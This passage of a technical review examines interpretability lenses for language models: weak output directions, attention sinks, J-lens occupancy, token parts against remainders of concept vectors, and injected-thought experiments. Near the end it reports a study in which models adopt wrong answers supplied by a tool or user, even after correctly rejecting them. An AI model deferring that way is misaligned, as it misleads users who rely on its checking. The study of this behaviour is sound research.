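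Xu checked this by taking the difference between the two leading tokens' rows in the output matrix and measuring how much of its squared length lies in the weakest band. A random difference would have 5 per cent of its squared length there, and the leading pair had several times as much. Most of this excess also appears with common tokens in general. Pairs drawn by frequency had 7 to 11 times the share of pairs drawn evenly from the vocabulary, and the leading pair had only 1.3 to 1.6 times the share of the frequency-based pairs.

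The effect varied widely between documents. Relative to the random changes, the median document's loss differed by only −0.13 to 0.02 nats, and the worst-hit tenth of documents accounted for most of the excess. These were mainly documents where the leading candidates differed a lot within the weakest band. In nine of the ten models, removing the strongest band raised the loss at least as much as removing the weakest, so the weakest directions are not the most important overall. But the weakest band has an unusually large effect on the prediction for how little it moves the scores.

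Xu fixed many of the comparisons in advance and marks those that failed as "not established". One test replaced the weakest-band component of a document's final vector with that of a donor document, whose top token was the first document's second choice. In nine models this shifted the odds between the two tokens towards the donor's top token by more than random replacements did, but in Qwen3-8B the interval included zero. Xu also suspected that the strongest directions exclude implausible tokens, but the data did not show this. The experiments cover only the final vector, so they don't show whether the results hold at earlier layers, where most lens readings are taken.

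*HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) seems to conflict with this result. It reported that the top-ranked tokens kept their places after the weakest 5 per cent of directions were removed. Xu repeated the removal in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models from that study, and the top token stayed first in 47 per cent of documents, compared with 68 per cent after random removals of equal length. Differences in prompts and scoring may explain part of the gap, but Xu's version has the better control.

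Hu and colleagues call these directions a "reasoning subspace" because a classifier given only this component is good at detecting false answers. It did much better than one given the same number of randomly chosen singular directions, so the component contains information about correctness, but this doesn't show that it is involved in reasoning. If the component helps decide between closely matched candidates, it would probably differ between high-confidence and low-confidence answers even if it had nothing to do with reasoning.

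### Effects through normalisation

Xu held the scale of the final normalisation fixed in the main experiments, which isolates the direct effect on the scores. A weakly read direction can also affect the scores through the normalisation. If a final vector of length 10 gains a perpendicular component of length 7.5 that the output matrix does not read, its length grows to 12.5, and normalisation shrinks the original part to 80 per cent of its previous size. A 2-point lead for the top token over the runner-up would then fall to 1.6, and its odds would fall from 7.4:1 to 5:1. This makes the model less confident without changing the ranking.

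Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that work this way. They write almost entirely into the effective null space, and much of their effect on the loss disappears if the normalisation's scale can't change. The same paper reports such *entropy neurons* in several other model families. Tighidet and colleagues found that entropy neurons also suppress copying from the prompt. For example, when the prompt says that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, still completes the repeated sentence with "English". With 12 of these neurons fixed at their average values, it answers "Japanese". Fixing the neurons made the model switch between the prompt and its learned knowledge in only about 1 per cent of prompts, but nearly all random sets of neurons caused fewer switches.

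Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) pick up these directions too. SAE features are meant to be active rarely, but some, called dense features or dense latents, are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. To test whether these are errors of training, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the subspace of the dense features from activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned hardly any dense features, which suggests that the first SAE's dense features reflect something real in the residual stream.

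At layer 25, the model's last, Sun and colleagues then measured how much of each feature's detecting vector lies in the ten weakest directions of the output matrix. For 0.4 per cent of features, the part in those directions had more than a fifth of the vector's length, compared with about 7 per cent for a random vector. Three quarters of these features were dense, accounting for 40 per cent of all dense features in that SAE. A fifth of the length is only 4 per cent of the squared length, so even these vectors may lie mostly outside the ten directions.

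A reader can learn almost nothing from the tokens that these features promote, because most are odd vocabulary entries that the model rarely saw in training. But removing some of the features changed the spread of the model's predictions far more than removing random features did, and for the strongest, the effect shrank when Sun and colleagues froze the normalisation. Other features in the group had little effect. Elsewhere in the network, dense features track things like the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and some in the last layer promote large sets of tokens with the same first letter. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and their interpretations come mainly from one model.

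### Dark signals and attention sinks

Cancedda suggested in 2024 that a model might instead use the weakest directions to store long-range information, where it wouldn't interfere with next-token prediction. Cancedda called the components of the residual stream along these directions "dark", after dark matter, and removed them from LLaMA-2 models after one layer at a time. In the 13B model, removing them in the early and middle layers raised the loss more than removing random directions did, and often made the model repeat itself.

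The main reason is the first position in the text. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head must attend to something even when no position holds useful information. Many heads attend to the marker that opens every text, which makes that position an *attention sink*. In LLaMA-2 13B, an early feed-forward network writes a very long and almost completely dark vector at this position, and later layers keep it there until near the end.

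To separate the sink from other uses of the dark directions, Cancedda swapped the dark components of two texts at matching positions. The opening marker's vector is the same in every text, so the swap left the sink intact and changed only later positions. The extra loss from the dark directions disappeared, but it returned when Cancedda removed them at the first position alone. When the dark band was kept, removing another 25 per cent of the model's directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

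According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the sink forms when a few early feed-forward blocks produce the huge values and normalisation then makes the affected vectors nearly identical, which gives attention heads a fixed target. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) explains why later layers don't shrink the values again. In four small models, most of the matrices that take input from the residual stream barely respond to these coordinates, while the layers continue to add to them. When the researchers forced one of these matrices to respond, the model became less responsive elsewhere and the huge values persisted. These matrices are inside the network, so a direction can be weakly read there, at the output, or in both places.

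The details vary by model. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that Gemma 7B makes the first position stand out by shrinking the other vectors instead. Cancedda's experiments left unclear what dark components do at later positions. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) examines whether they are connected with how a model uses its context. Xu's results show that, at the last layer, dark components affect predictions at ordinary positions.

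Because of the sink, a logit-lens list at the first position reflects very little of the vector. Nearly all of the vector's length lies in directions to which the output matrix hardly responds, but later layers depend on that part of the vector.

### Span, amplification and sparse share

How much of the space the weakest 5 per cent of directions take up depends on the measure. By rank they are 5 per cent. By total squared amplification they are about 2 per cent, going by Xu's singular values. But in Llama 3.1 8B they hold 24 per cent of the final normalised vector's squared length, and removing that component changes the prediction 4.3 times as much as a random removal of equal length. (Xu computed the last two figures without the learned gain, so the directions differ slightly.)

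An even output matrix doesn't make the sparse share high. If a residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and the vocabulary has 4,096 tokens whose directions are perpendicular and equally long, the matrix has full rank and amplifies every direction equally. But the best 25 tokens still account for only about 5 per cent of a random vector. Conversely, a vector that lies exactly along one token's direction has a sparse share of 100 per cent, even if the matrix hardly amplifies that direction.

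The J-lens's token directions form a different matrix with its own singular values, so the measurements on the output matrix apply directly only to the logit lens and the final layer. A low J-lens share for a concept vector therefore doesn't mean that the output matrix discards the rest of the vector. Any claim about how much of the space tokens "occupy" needs to specify whether it refers to span, amplification or sparse share.

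## How much of a whole activation a few token directions account for

The sparse share matters most to someone reading a short list of tokens, because the list covers only a few directions. Gurnee and colleagues measured it for whole activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They concentrated on the *workspace layers*, the band from roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth where J-lens readings are coherent and the next token does not yet dominate them. In these layers, about 25 token directions at a time did better than random directions, but explained at most 10 per cent more of the variance.

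### Counting against a random control

At each position and each sampled layer, Gurnee and colleagues decomposed the activation into $K$ token directions. They did the same with a set of random directions and compared how much each additional direction improved the reconstruction. An activation's *occupancy* is the number of token directions that improve the reconstruction by more than random directions do. The *excess share* is how much more of the activation token directions account for than random directions do, with $K$ set to the layer's median occupancy.

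The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how the two results are related:

| Directions used | Gain from the latest token | Gain from the latest random direction | Excess share so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 0.50% | 2.50% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.45% | 3.05% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.40% | 3.15% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.35% | 3.10% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.30% | 3.00% |

The fourth token adds less than the fourth random direction, so the occupancy is 3. The excess share also peaks at three tokens, because it grows only while each new token adds more than the corresponding random direction. A different $K$ would therefore not give a much larger excess in a typical activation. The raw share is 4.5 per cent at three tokens here, but it keeps growing as the search adds more tokens.

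The paper describes the control as a random set "of the same size", which could mean either $K$ random directions or a random dictionary as large as the vocabulary, from which the search picks the best $K$. Only the second reading fits the results. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction chosen without a search explains about 0.02 per cent of a vector. If the control were $K$ such directions, a search through 100,000 token directions would find hundreds of tokens that each explained more than that, even if the tokens had nothing to do with the activation, and the occupancy would be far above 25.

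Even with a vocabulary-sized control, a token doesn't need to match very well to count. By the chance calculation given earlier, the 25th pick from 100,000 random directions explains about 0.3 per cent of a vector in 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of about 0.05.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, occupancy is near zero through the first third of the layers, then rises to a plateau with a median of around 25 in the workspace layers. The value varies between contexts. Gurnee and colleagues report an excess share below 10 per cent in each of the five workspace layers for which they give it.

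Elsewhere, the paper describes the 10 per cent as a limit on the token part's share of the total variance, but the limit applies to the excess over what random directions would explain. If the model had 4,096 dimensions, random directions would explain about 8.5 per cent, so an excess of 10 per cent would mean a raw share of 18 or 19 per cent. With 8,192 dimensions, the raw share would be about 14 per cent. Some of the variance that the subtraction removes may still belong to the tokens, since a token direction can match the activation well even if a random direction would match it equally well. Even if all of that variance belongs to the tokens, more than four fifths of the activation would lie outside the token part.

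### What changes with depth

Gurnee and colleagues also measured the *effective rank* of the J-lens directions at each layer. They defined it as the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a given share of the variance across all token directions. This fraction is small in the early layers and rises sharply around the start of the workspace layers, where the directions spread over most of the residual stream. It rises again, less steeply, in the last few layers. There the average Jacobian approaches the identity matrix, so the J-lens directions become the rows of the output matrix.

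The token directions have low rank in early layers, which makes the low occupancy there harder to interpret. If all token directions lie in a small subspace, no sum of them can reconstruct anything outside it, while the random directions span the whole space. Occupancy could then be near zero even if the activation contained much that the model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether early layers lack such content or the lens fails to find it.

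They did find a change at the same depth without using the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced the country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about layer 38 (on their scale of 0 to 100), it stayed close to one country and switched abruptly to the other at some threshold. So the boundary is probably a real feature of the model, although the layers before it may still contain something nameable.

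*An exploration of the J lens*, an unfinished analysis written for a research-programme application, is more sceptical about the early layers. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, the strongest early directions each raised the scores of a huge number of tokens by a tiny amount, and many of those tokens never appeared in the author's text sample. The author concludes that the apparent similarity between Gemma's early layers comes from counting every vocabulary token equally, and suspects the same of Claude's but can't check. The effective rank also counts every token equally, so tokens the model would rarely output may affect it too.

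The layer pattern doesn't seem to depend much on the number of prompts. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, a lens built from a single prompt already separates early layers from late ones, and 100 prompts give nearly the same picture as 1,000.

Such similarity scores can be misleading, however, because two lenses can look fairly similar even if one of them reflects nothing that the model learned. Layers add to the residual stream without erasing it, so every J-lens direction contains a copy of the token's row in the output matrix. In *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of lens matrices for an open model, the directions from the randomly initialised model had a cosine of 0.509 with those from the fully trained one. The cosine fell to 0.008 after the copied row was subtracted.

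### Why 25 directions are not 25 ideas

Occupancy counts token directions, and one idea can use many of them. Suppose an activation consists of nothing but a general "animal" direction. Each animal word's token direction has 30 per cent of its squared length along "animal" and the rest in a direction of its own. The best combination of $m$ animal words then explains

$$\frac{0.3m}{0.3m + 0.7}$$

of the activation. One word explains 30 per cent, five explain 68 per cent and 25 explain 91 per cent, because the words' individual parts increasingly average out. The 25th word still adds about 0.3 per cent, roughly what the 25th random direction would add in 4,096 dimensions. This activation would have an occupancy of 25 or slightly more, although it contains one idea.

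To measure capacity in concepts, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 comma-separated words and applied the J-lens at each comma. They counted a list word as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens at any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words read so far were present at a time. This number stayed flat as the list went on, with older words dropping out. At a single layer (layer 79), only one or two were present.

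Lists from one category gave a very different result. After only a few animals, nearly the whole 80-word family was present, including animals the model had not read yet, so it can't have been remembering those from the list. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model representing the shared category through the tokens that belong to it. Even after the single word *shark*, the words *whale*, *fish*, *swimming*, *submarine* and *ocean* were present.

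The count of 80 also depends on pooling the top-25 lists across layers. Each layer's list holds only 25 tokens, so at least 55 of the 80 words must be missing from any single list. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 layers, and about 14 of them are in the workspace band, which gives up to 350 places. The count of six for unrelated words is also higher because of this pooling, and they suggest that the model increases its capacity by storing different concepts at different layers.

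When the list changed category, the old words quickly disappeared from the readout. After eight animals, a single colour word made colours dominate. In lists made of four 20-word blocks, each category lasted throughout its block and disappeared within a few words of the next block. The old words therefore disappear mainly because a new category begins, not because of the number of tokens since the model read them.

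Capacity also seems to depend on how the model must use the content. Gurnee and colleagues had it copy a sentence while thinking about two other things. With two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, a position that showed one also showed the other 46 per cent of the time, close to the 53 per cent in a shuffled control. With a concept and an arithmetic problem, the figure was 9 per cent, against 29 per cent in the control. The model can apparently hold two concepts at one position quite easily, but doing a calculation tends to keep other content out.

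These experiments use ranks in the readout, whereas occupancy comes from the decomposition, so one can't subtract two unrelated words from an occupancy of 25 and conclude that 23 tokens are left to explain. But the experiments make it very unlikely that the model is representing 25 independent thoughts.

### Centring, scale and the number of tokens

Variance is measured around a mean, but the decomposition that Gurnee and colleagues describe rebuilds the whole activation, including the mean. This could matter a lot if activations have a large component in common. Suppose that component makes up half of the average squared length, and the token directions explain 10 per cent of the total. If they explain none of the common component, their share rises to 20 per cent once the mean is subtracted. If they explain a fifth of the common component and nothing else, their share falls to zero. The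 second case would be worse for anyone reading the tokens, because the list would be the same for every input.

The token directions can have a common component too. Subtracting the vocabulary average from the output matrix, as Xu did, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but shifts every token direction, which changes the shares. The ban on negative weights makes this more serious, because a non-negative sum cannot cancel a component that all the token directions share. Repeating the capacity measurement with the average subtracted would show how much of the result depends on the common component.

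Rescaling the residual stream, in contrast, doesn't change shares of variance or occupancy, because multiplying an activation by 5 also multiplies its token part and its remainder by 5. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) notes that a network could multiply its residual stream by a different positive number at each layer and still compute the same function. Any lens measurement that changes under this rescaling can't be compared across depth.

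Raw shares without a control depend more on the number of tokens than the excess share does. Gurnee and colleagues used 16 tokens for the concept vectors with a share of 6 to 7 per cent, and 25 tokens for another set with a share of roughly 10 to 15 per cent. In 4,096 dimensions, going from 16 to 25 tokens would by itself raise the chance level from 5.8 to 8.5 per cent, so part of the difference between the two sets may come from the number of tokens.

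Conclusions about what J-space contains may be less fragile. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) reports a "J-space depletion" effect in Gemma models, based on animal categories. The effect held with 5, 15 and 25 tokens in the 9-billion-parameter model, and with 15 and 25 but apparently not 5 in the 2-billion-parameter model. But this effect is a different quantity from the excess share.

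### A few very large coordinates

Some models have a few activation coordinates with values far larger than the rest, and measuring by squared length exaggerates their importance. In an activation with 4,095 entries of size 1 and one of size 100, the large entry accounts for 71 per cent of the squared length. If the token directions explain 15 per cent of everything else but none of the large entry, their share of the whole is only 4.4 per cent. A single token whose direction lies along the large coordinate would explain 71 per cent by itself, whatever the text is about.

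Unusually long activations can also dominate the result when researchers pool positions. In a pooled sum of squares, an activation 100 times as long as the others counts as much as 10,000 of them. The first position in a text can be an attention sink with a very long activation. Averaging each activation's own share avoids this problem, as does taking a median, which Gurnee and colleagues report for occupancy.

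Activations with large norms can also distort the lens itself. Gurnee and colleagues tried excluding the first few positions and positions with outlying norms from the average Jacobian, but none of the choices they tried changed the results much. For the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, the reviewer's team left out the first four tokens because of their high norm.

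Outliers mattered much more in the failed GPT-2 replication mentioned earlier. Its author compared lenses by the rank each gave the model's own top prediction on 60 held-out prompts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-2 Small, leaving out the first 16 positions during fitting improved the J-lens's average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 1,937. Leaving out 32 improved it to 408, but the J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

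Hoping to find a cleaner structure, the author then kept only the largest 1 per cent of entries in the lens matrix, and the J-lens now won at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ranked first across all 60 prompts, and all were generic filler. Filler such as commas and spaces is common in any text, so a lens that always puts it near the top can get good ranks without using any information from the prompt. The remaining entries were mostly in two of GPT-2's three known outlier coordinates.

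The replication is weaker evidence against the J-lens than it first appears, because its main test is predicting the next token. The J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Gurnee and colleagues attribute to its purpose. A second test is harder to dismiss because it covers tokens one to five positions further ahead, which the J-lens is supposed to capture. There, the J-lens trailed the logit lens by 8 to 9 nats at one layer of GPT-2 Small. The replication's author is a self-described beginner who used AI to help write all the code, though the implementation passed a numerical check of its derivatives. GPT-2 is also much smaller than the models in Anthropic's experiments, and the tests don't measure shares of variance.

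The final normalisation can also produce outliers. In Gemma 4 31B, the normalisation's learned gain shrinks some coordinates about 30 times more than others. *An exploration of the J lens* found that without the gain in the lens matrix, a few directions seemed to hold nearly all the variance, yet adding them to activations had little effect on the output. Removing eight coordinates had roughly the same effect on the analysis as restoring the gain. Anyone measuring shares or effective rank on an open model therefore has to decide whether to include the gain in the token directions, and in a model like this one, that decision could change the result completely.

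### Related measurements on open models

Several people have applied the J-lens to open models, but the quantities they call capacity or test by removal are not occupancy or the excess share. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, takes the J-lens directions of 4,096 common tokens and computes their *participation ratio*:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_n^2}$$

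Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the token directions along their $i$-th independent axis. If ten axes have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is 10. In the middle layers, it is between 200 and 600. The ratio measures how varied the whole dictionary is, and it would be the same even if the model only ever used one token at a time.

A dictionary of token directions can have a participation ratio of a few hundred and still spread over most of the residual stream, as Claude's J-lens directions were found to do. Suppose 100 axes have variance 10 and another 3,000 have variance 0.3. The participation ratio is only about 350, because squaring the variances gives most of the weight to the strong axes, but capturing 90 per cent of the variance takes nearly 2,500 axes. Ostrow and colleagues fitted power laws to the 100 largest singular values of Jacobians from four open models,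 and a spectrum with a few strong directions and a long tail would produce this kind of gap between the two measures.

Elie states that everything on the page except a short personal note is "vibe coded". An AI agent ran the experiments almost autonomously and wrote the article, while Elie, who isn't an expert in the field, went through the results with it. According to the page, the measurements also change with the text used to fit the lens, though two independent fits of the same model agreed closely, with a similarity score of about 0.997. I'd give the range of 200 to 600 little weight until someone replicates it.

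*JLence*, a hobby project on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with up to 9 billion parameters, reproduces the division into early, middle and late layers. The J-lens's top token almost never matches the model's prediction in the early layers, matches it slightly more often in the middle, and nearly always matches it at the end. But removing the most active token directions did not harm reasoning more selectively than removing the same number of random directions.

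In Gemma 2 9B, the project removed a fixed set of 40 leading directions from the J-lens matrix at layers 15 to 32. Scores on multi-step reasoning fell by 35.6 per cent, compared with 31.8 per cent when random directions were removed. Scores on simpler tasks fell by 17.4 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for random directions. J-space differs from this fixed set because its chosen tokens change with every activation. A per-activation version on the Qwen models also did not show the selective effect, and the random control did at least as much damage. The project's author suspects that the effect needs larger models and a proper sparse decomposition, but has not tested either.

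## Concepts and text properties split into a token part and a remainder

Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors from "Tell me about" prompts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A token part of 16 tokens accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in these vectors, taking the median across concepts and workspace layers. The share was this low even though tokens should account for more of a concept vector than of a whole activation. A whole activation contains a lot of material with no obvious name, such as details of grammar and formatting, and subtracting the average for other concepts removes most of what is unrelated to the concept. Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the token part or the remainder determines what the model says.

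### Naming an item and reporting a thought

In the first experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the item the model would have named for another from the same category, such as *Soccer* for *Rugby*, at every token position. They used fourteen categories and picked only replacements outside the model's ten most likely answers.

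The replacement reached the top five in 88 per cent of trials with pure J-lens directions, 59 per cent with the token parts of the concept vectors, and 5 per cent with the remainders. The token part probably does worse than a pure direction because it blends several tokens, some of which name related things rather than the item itself.

All three kinds of swap had the same strength, which favors the token part because the remainder is normally about 3.8 times as long. The swaps therefore show which direction has more effect per unit of length, but not which part contributes more at its natural size.

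A second experiment partly fills this gap by varying the strength. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. When they started the reply with a claim that it had detected something, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", even though they had injected nothing. The J-lens also listed *elephant* at a comma in the question, which suggested that the model's answer depends partly on what the lens can read there. To test this, they added the J-lens direction for a concept such as *lightning* throughout the user's message. In most trials, the model then reported that concept. It said "lightning" only where it had to name the thought.

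They then injected the two parts of each concept vector separately. At its best strength, the token part produced reports nearly as often as pure J-lens directions did. The remainder produced few, even at strengths several times greater, so being longer than the token part in an ordinary concept vector probably wouldn't make up the difference. The researchers read the answer at an opening quotation mark, where the model has to name something, so the experiment measures which concept the model names, not whether it can detect an injection.

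### Clamping the token coordinates

Even the remainder's small effect might pass through token directions, if later layers detect the concept in the remainder and write it back along its token direction. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the remainder experiments while *clamping* the relevant token coordinates, or resetting them at every position and layer to their values from an undisturbed run. The remainder's effect fell to zero in the swap experiment and almost to zero in the injection experiment.

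This result is less informative than it looks, because a clamp that includes the last layers would stop almost any intervention from making the model say the target word. In those layers, the J-lens directions are nearly the same as the rows of the output matrix. Holding the activation's coordinate along the word's row at its normal value therefore keeps the word's score near normal, whatever happened in earlier layers.

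Questions with an unspoken intermediate step avoid this problem because the answer is a different word from the intermediate concept. For 90 such questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each intermediate concept by averaging over prompts that imply it through different cues and ask different things about it. They allowed the token part 25 tokens, which typically explained 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping the token parts changed the model's top answer to the one that fits the new concept in 61 per cent of trials, about as often as swapping pure J-lens directions (60 per cent). Swapping the remainders did so in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when they clamped the intermediate's token coordinates.

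On a question about a spider's legs, such a clamp would hold *spider* fixed but let *8* and *6* change. The drop from 28 to 6 per cent is therefore much better evidence that the remainder works mainly through the concept's token directions. However, the clamp covers every token in the token part, and some of these may name likely answers, which would weaken this evidence.

### Why later layers respond to the small part

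A short component can have the larger effect if later layers respond to it more strongly. Gurnee and colleagues measured this response in the feed-forward (MLP) layers by passing one direction of length 1 at a time through the next MLP layer and dividing the length of the output by the median for random directions. For J-lens directions, this *gain* is near 1 before the workspace layers, rises to about 10 within them and falls near the end of the model. For the directions that individual neurons in the preceding layer write, it stays near 1 throughout.

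If an MLP layer amplified the token part ten times as much as the remainder, the token part would produce about 2.6 times as much output as the remainder, despite being shorter. It would produce more output at any ratio above 3.8. This is only a rough guide, because MLP layers aren't linear and the paper doesn't report the gain for the remainders. Gurnee and colleagues also measured gain by feeding in each direction alone, and they concede that the rest of the activation may change the gain in practice.

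Some of this amplification is built into the lens. The analysis by Ostrow and colleagues implies that the lens's directions favour whatever the later network responds to strongly on average. Random directions lack this advantage, so they are an easy control to beat. But the lens selects directions for their effect on the final layers, which does not by itself require a tenfold gain in the next MLP layer.

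Attention heads also have to carry a thought from the user's message to the reply for the model to report it. When its attention pattern is fixed, a head copies a linear function of the activation at another position, so one matrix describes what it copies. For each head, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly this matrix amplifies J-lens directions. They also measured whether it keeps tokens distinct, so that the output for *lightning* is still closer to the direction for *lightning* than to those for other tokens. They subtracted the score for random directions so that a head that copies everything would not qualify.

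The researchers called the best 1 per cent of heads in the workspace layers "broadcast heads". These heads scored clearly higher on both measures than the best heads for a randomly rotated set of J-lens directions. Switching off the broadcast heads cut the rate at which the model reported injected thoughts from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off equally many random heads in the same layers did not lower it. At the most affected layers, 67 per cent of the J-lens's top 25 tokens remained in the list, compared with 86 per cent for the random heads. Ordinary prediction changed much less. The top token differed at 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

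The evidence for the concept-vector split, the gain and the broadcast heads comes only from Anthropic's paper, but the power of pure J-lens directions has wider support. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* tested 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, adding a word's J-lens direction about halfway through the network. In 18 of the models, this ranked the word first among 1,500 candidates for 92 to 100 per cent of the words tested. In the other, Qwen3-8B, it did so for 52 per cent of words at that depth but 98.7 per cent at about three-quarters depth. The overlaps between token directions also predicted fairly well how the scores of other words changed, with a mean rank correlation of 0.70.

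### Text properties that the lens does not list

Conversely, an activation can register a property clearly while the property's name is missing from the lens. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a JavaScript function and asked it to imagine that the code was written in Python. They measured how strongly the J-lens picked up *python* and built a probe for real Python code from the difference between average activations. They then removed the probe's token part, which could use up to 25 tokens. They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 texts for each property.

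The instruction typically raised the lens reading for the property's name by several standard deviations, but the probe's reading stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Text that actually had the property moved the probe's reading by three to six standard deviations. This doesn't rule out that an instruction can change the remainder, because the code is the same with and without the instruction, and a probe that mainly registers Python's punctuation and indentation should therefore give the same reading.

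The results for real text are harder to explain away. Past-tense sentences moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while *past* stayed far down the lens's ranking. Anyone reading only the top tokens would have missed the tense, even though the activation clearly encodes it.

The model can also use such a property without its name appearing among the top lens tokens. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the next word of a passage that called for the past tense. It predicted a word in the right tense, although *past* never appeared among those tokens. When the question was about when the events took place, *past* did appear while the model was reading the same passage. The model also continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", although the name of the dialect appeared at few or no positions.

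Sometimes the name is present but has no effect on the task. In one test, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped *Spanish* for *French* in the accompanying question. The model then answered "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" when asked for the word for "hello" in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The lens listed *Spanish* in all of these tasks, and results were similar across eight passages. However, the swap covered only the question, so the model could have taken the language from the unmodified passage when continuing it.

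### A character count on a curve

Tests with line breaks don't have this weakness, because the swap covered every position. To continue a text with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eleven passages. In one, the model broke the line at about the right column although the lens showed no number tokens anywhere in the prompt. Swapping every number in the forties for the matching one in the sixties did not move the break. When they asked for the line's length, the model answered 46, number tokens appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

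An earlier experiment gives an example of a count without number tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. They averaged activations at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve somewhat like a helix, and six directions captured 95 per cent of the variance among them.

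A curve has a practical advantage over a straight line. If the counts lay along a line, the output of any linear readout would only rise or only fall with the count, so it could detect "more than 42" but could not respond most strongly to 42 itself. On a curve it can. Suppose each count $n$ lies on a circle at $(\cos\theta_n, \sin\theta_n)$. Its inner product with the point for 42 is then

$$\cos(\theta_n - \theta_{42})$$

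which is greatest when $n$ is 42. The model could also give every count its own perpendicular direction, but this would take 150 dimensions instead of six.

The model represents the line width on a similar curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so the inner product is largest when the count is a certain number of characters short of the width. In the circle example, rotating the counts by an angle $\delta$ moves the peak to the count whose angle is $\delta$ behind the width's. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the space left. The model combines this estimate with the length of the next word to determine whether to break the line.

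Removing the count's subspace had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, the researchers also replaced the average activation for that count with the average for another. This changed where the model broke the line, even when they replaced only the part within the six dimensions.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* did not use the J-lens, so it doesn't show how much of the curve lies along number tokens. Layer 2 also comes well before the layers where J-lens readings become coherent. But the number swap failed in Sonnet 4.5, so that larger model probably also breaks lines using a count that number tokens don't capture.

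### Whether verbal report is a fair test

The lens picks the direction that most raises a word's score on average, so counting how often the model then says the word favors this direction from the start. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they expected some link between the lens and verbal report because of how the lens is built. The objection is strong for the naming experiment, where the token part succeeds at nearly the same thing the lens selects for.

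That explanation is weaker for questions with an intermediate step, where swapping the intermediate concept took effect roughly 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer. If the swaps worked because the direction for *spider* contained some of the direction for *8*, both should take effect at the same depth. One swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing *France* with *China* changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave, and such country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials. The same experiment with number words worked in none of 48 trials at normal strength.

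The token part's advantage shrinks when the test no longer requires the word itself, as we would expect if the objection were right. In the naming experiment, the token part succeeded about twelve times as often as the remainder (59 against 5 per cent), but on questions with an intermediate step it succeeded only about twice as often (61 against 28 per cent). These ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the two experiments differ in their vectors, token limits and success criteria.

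*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic of how models respond when a tool or a user supplies an answer, is the clearest counterexample. A calculator might report, for example, that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the answer is 127. Models often adopted a wrong answer even if they had correctly rejected it when asked to check it. In logic problems, they did so 93 to 100 per cent of the time.

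Using a J-lens decomposition, Kawada and Kellis found that the state determining whether a Llama model adopts a supplied answer was entirely in the remainder, not the token part. They reproduced this separation in a Qwen model. Adopting an answer changes the text the model produces, so the token part does not always control what a model says. In these models, the token part seems to have more to do with the verdict they give when asked to check an answer.

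A model's reports can also change without a change in the representation behind them. *A Bag of Concepts?* tested three open models on sentences that differ in who does what to whom, such as which of two people treated the other. In all three, simple classifiers could recover the roles almost perfectly from the full residual stream. In two of them, pushing activations along a direction for a role changed which entity the model named as the one who acted. If the push had reassigned the roles, it would also have reduced the difference between the model's answers to sentences with opposite roles, but it reduced that difference no more than control pushes of equal length did. Removing the ten most active lens directions specifically damaged role assignment in only one model, Gemma 3 27B.

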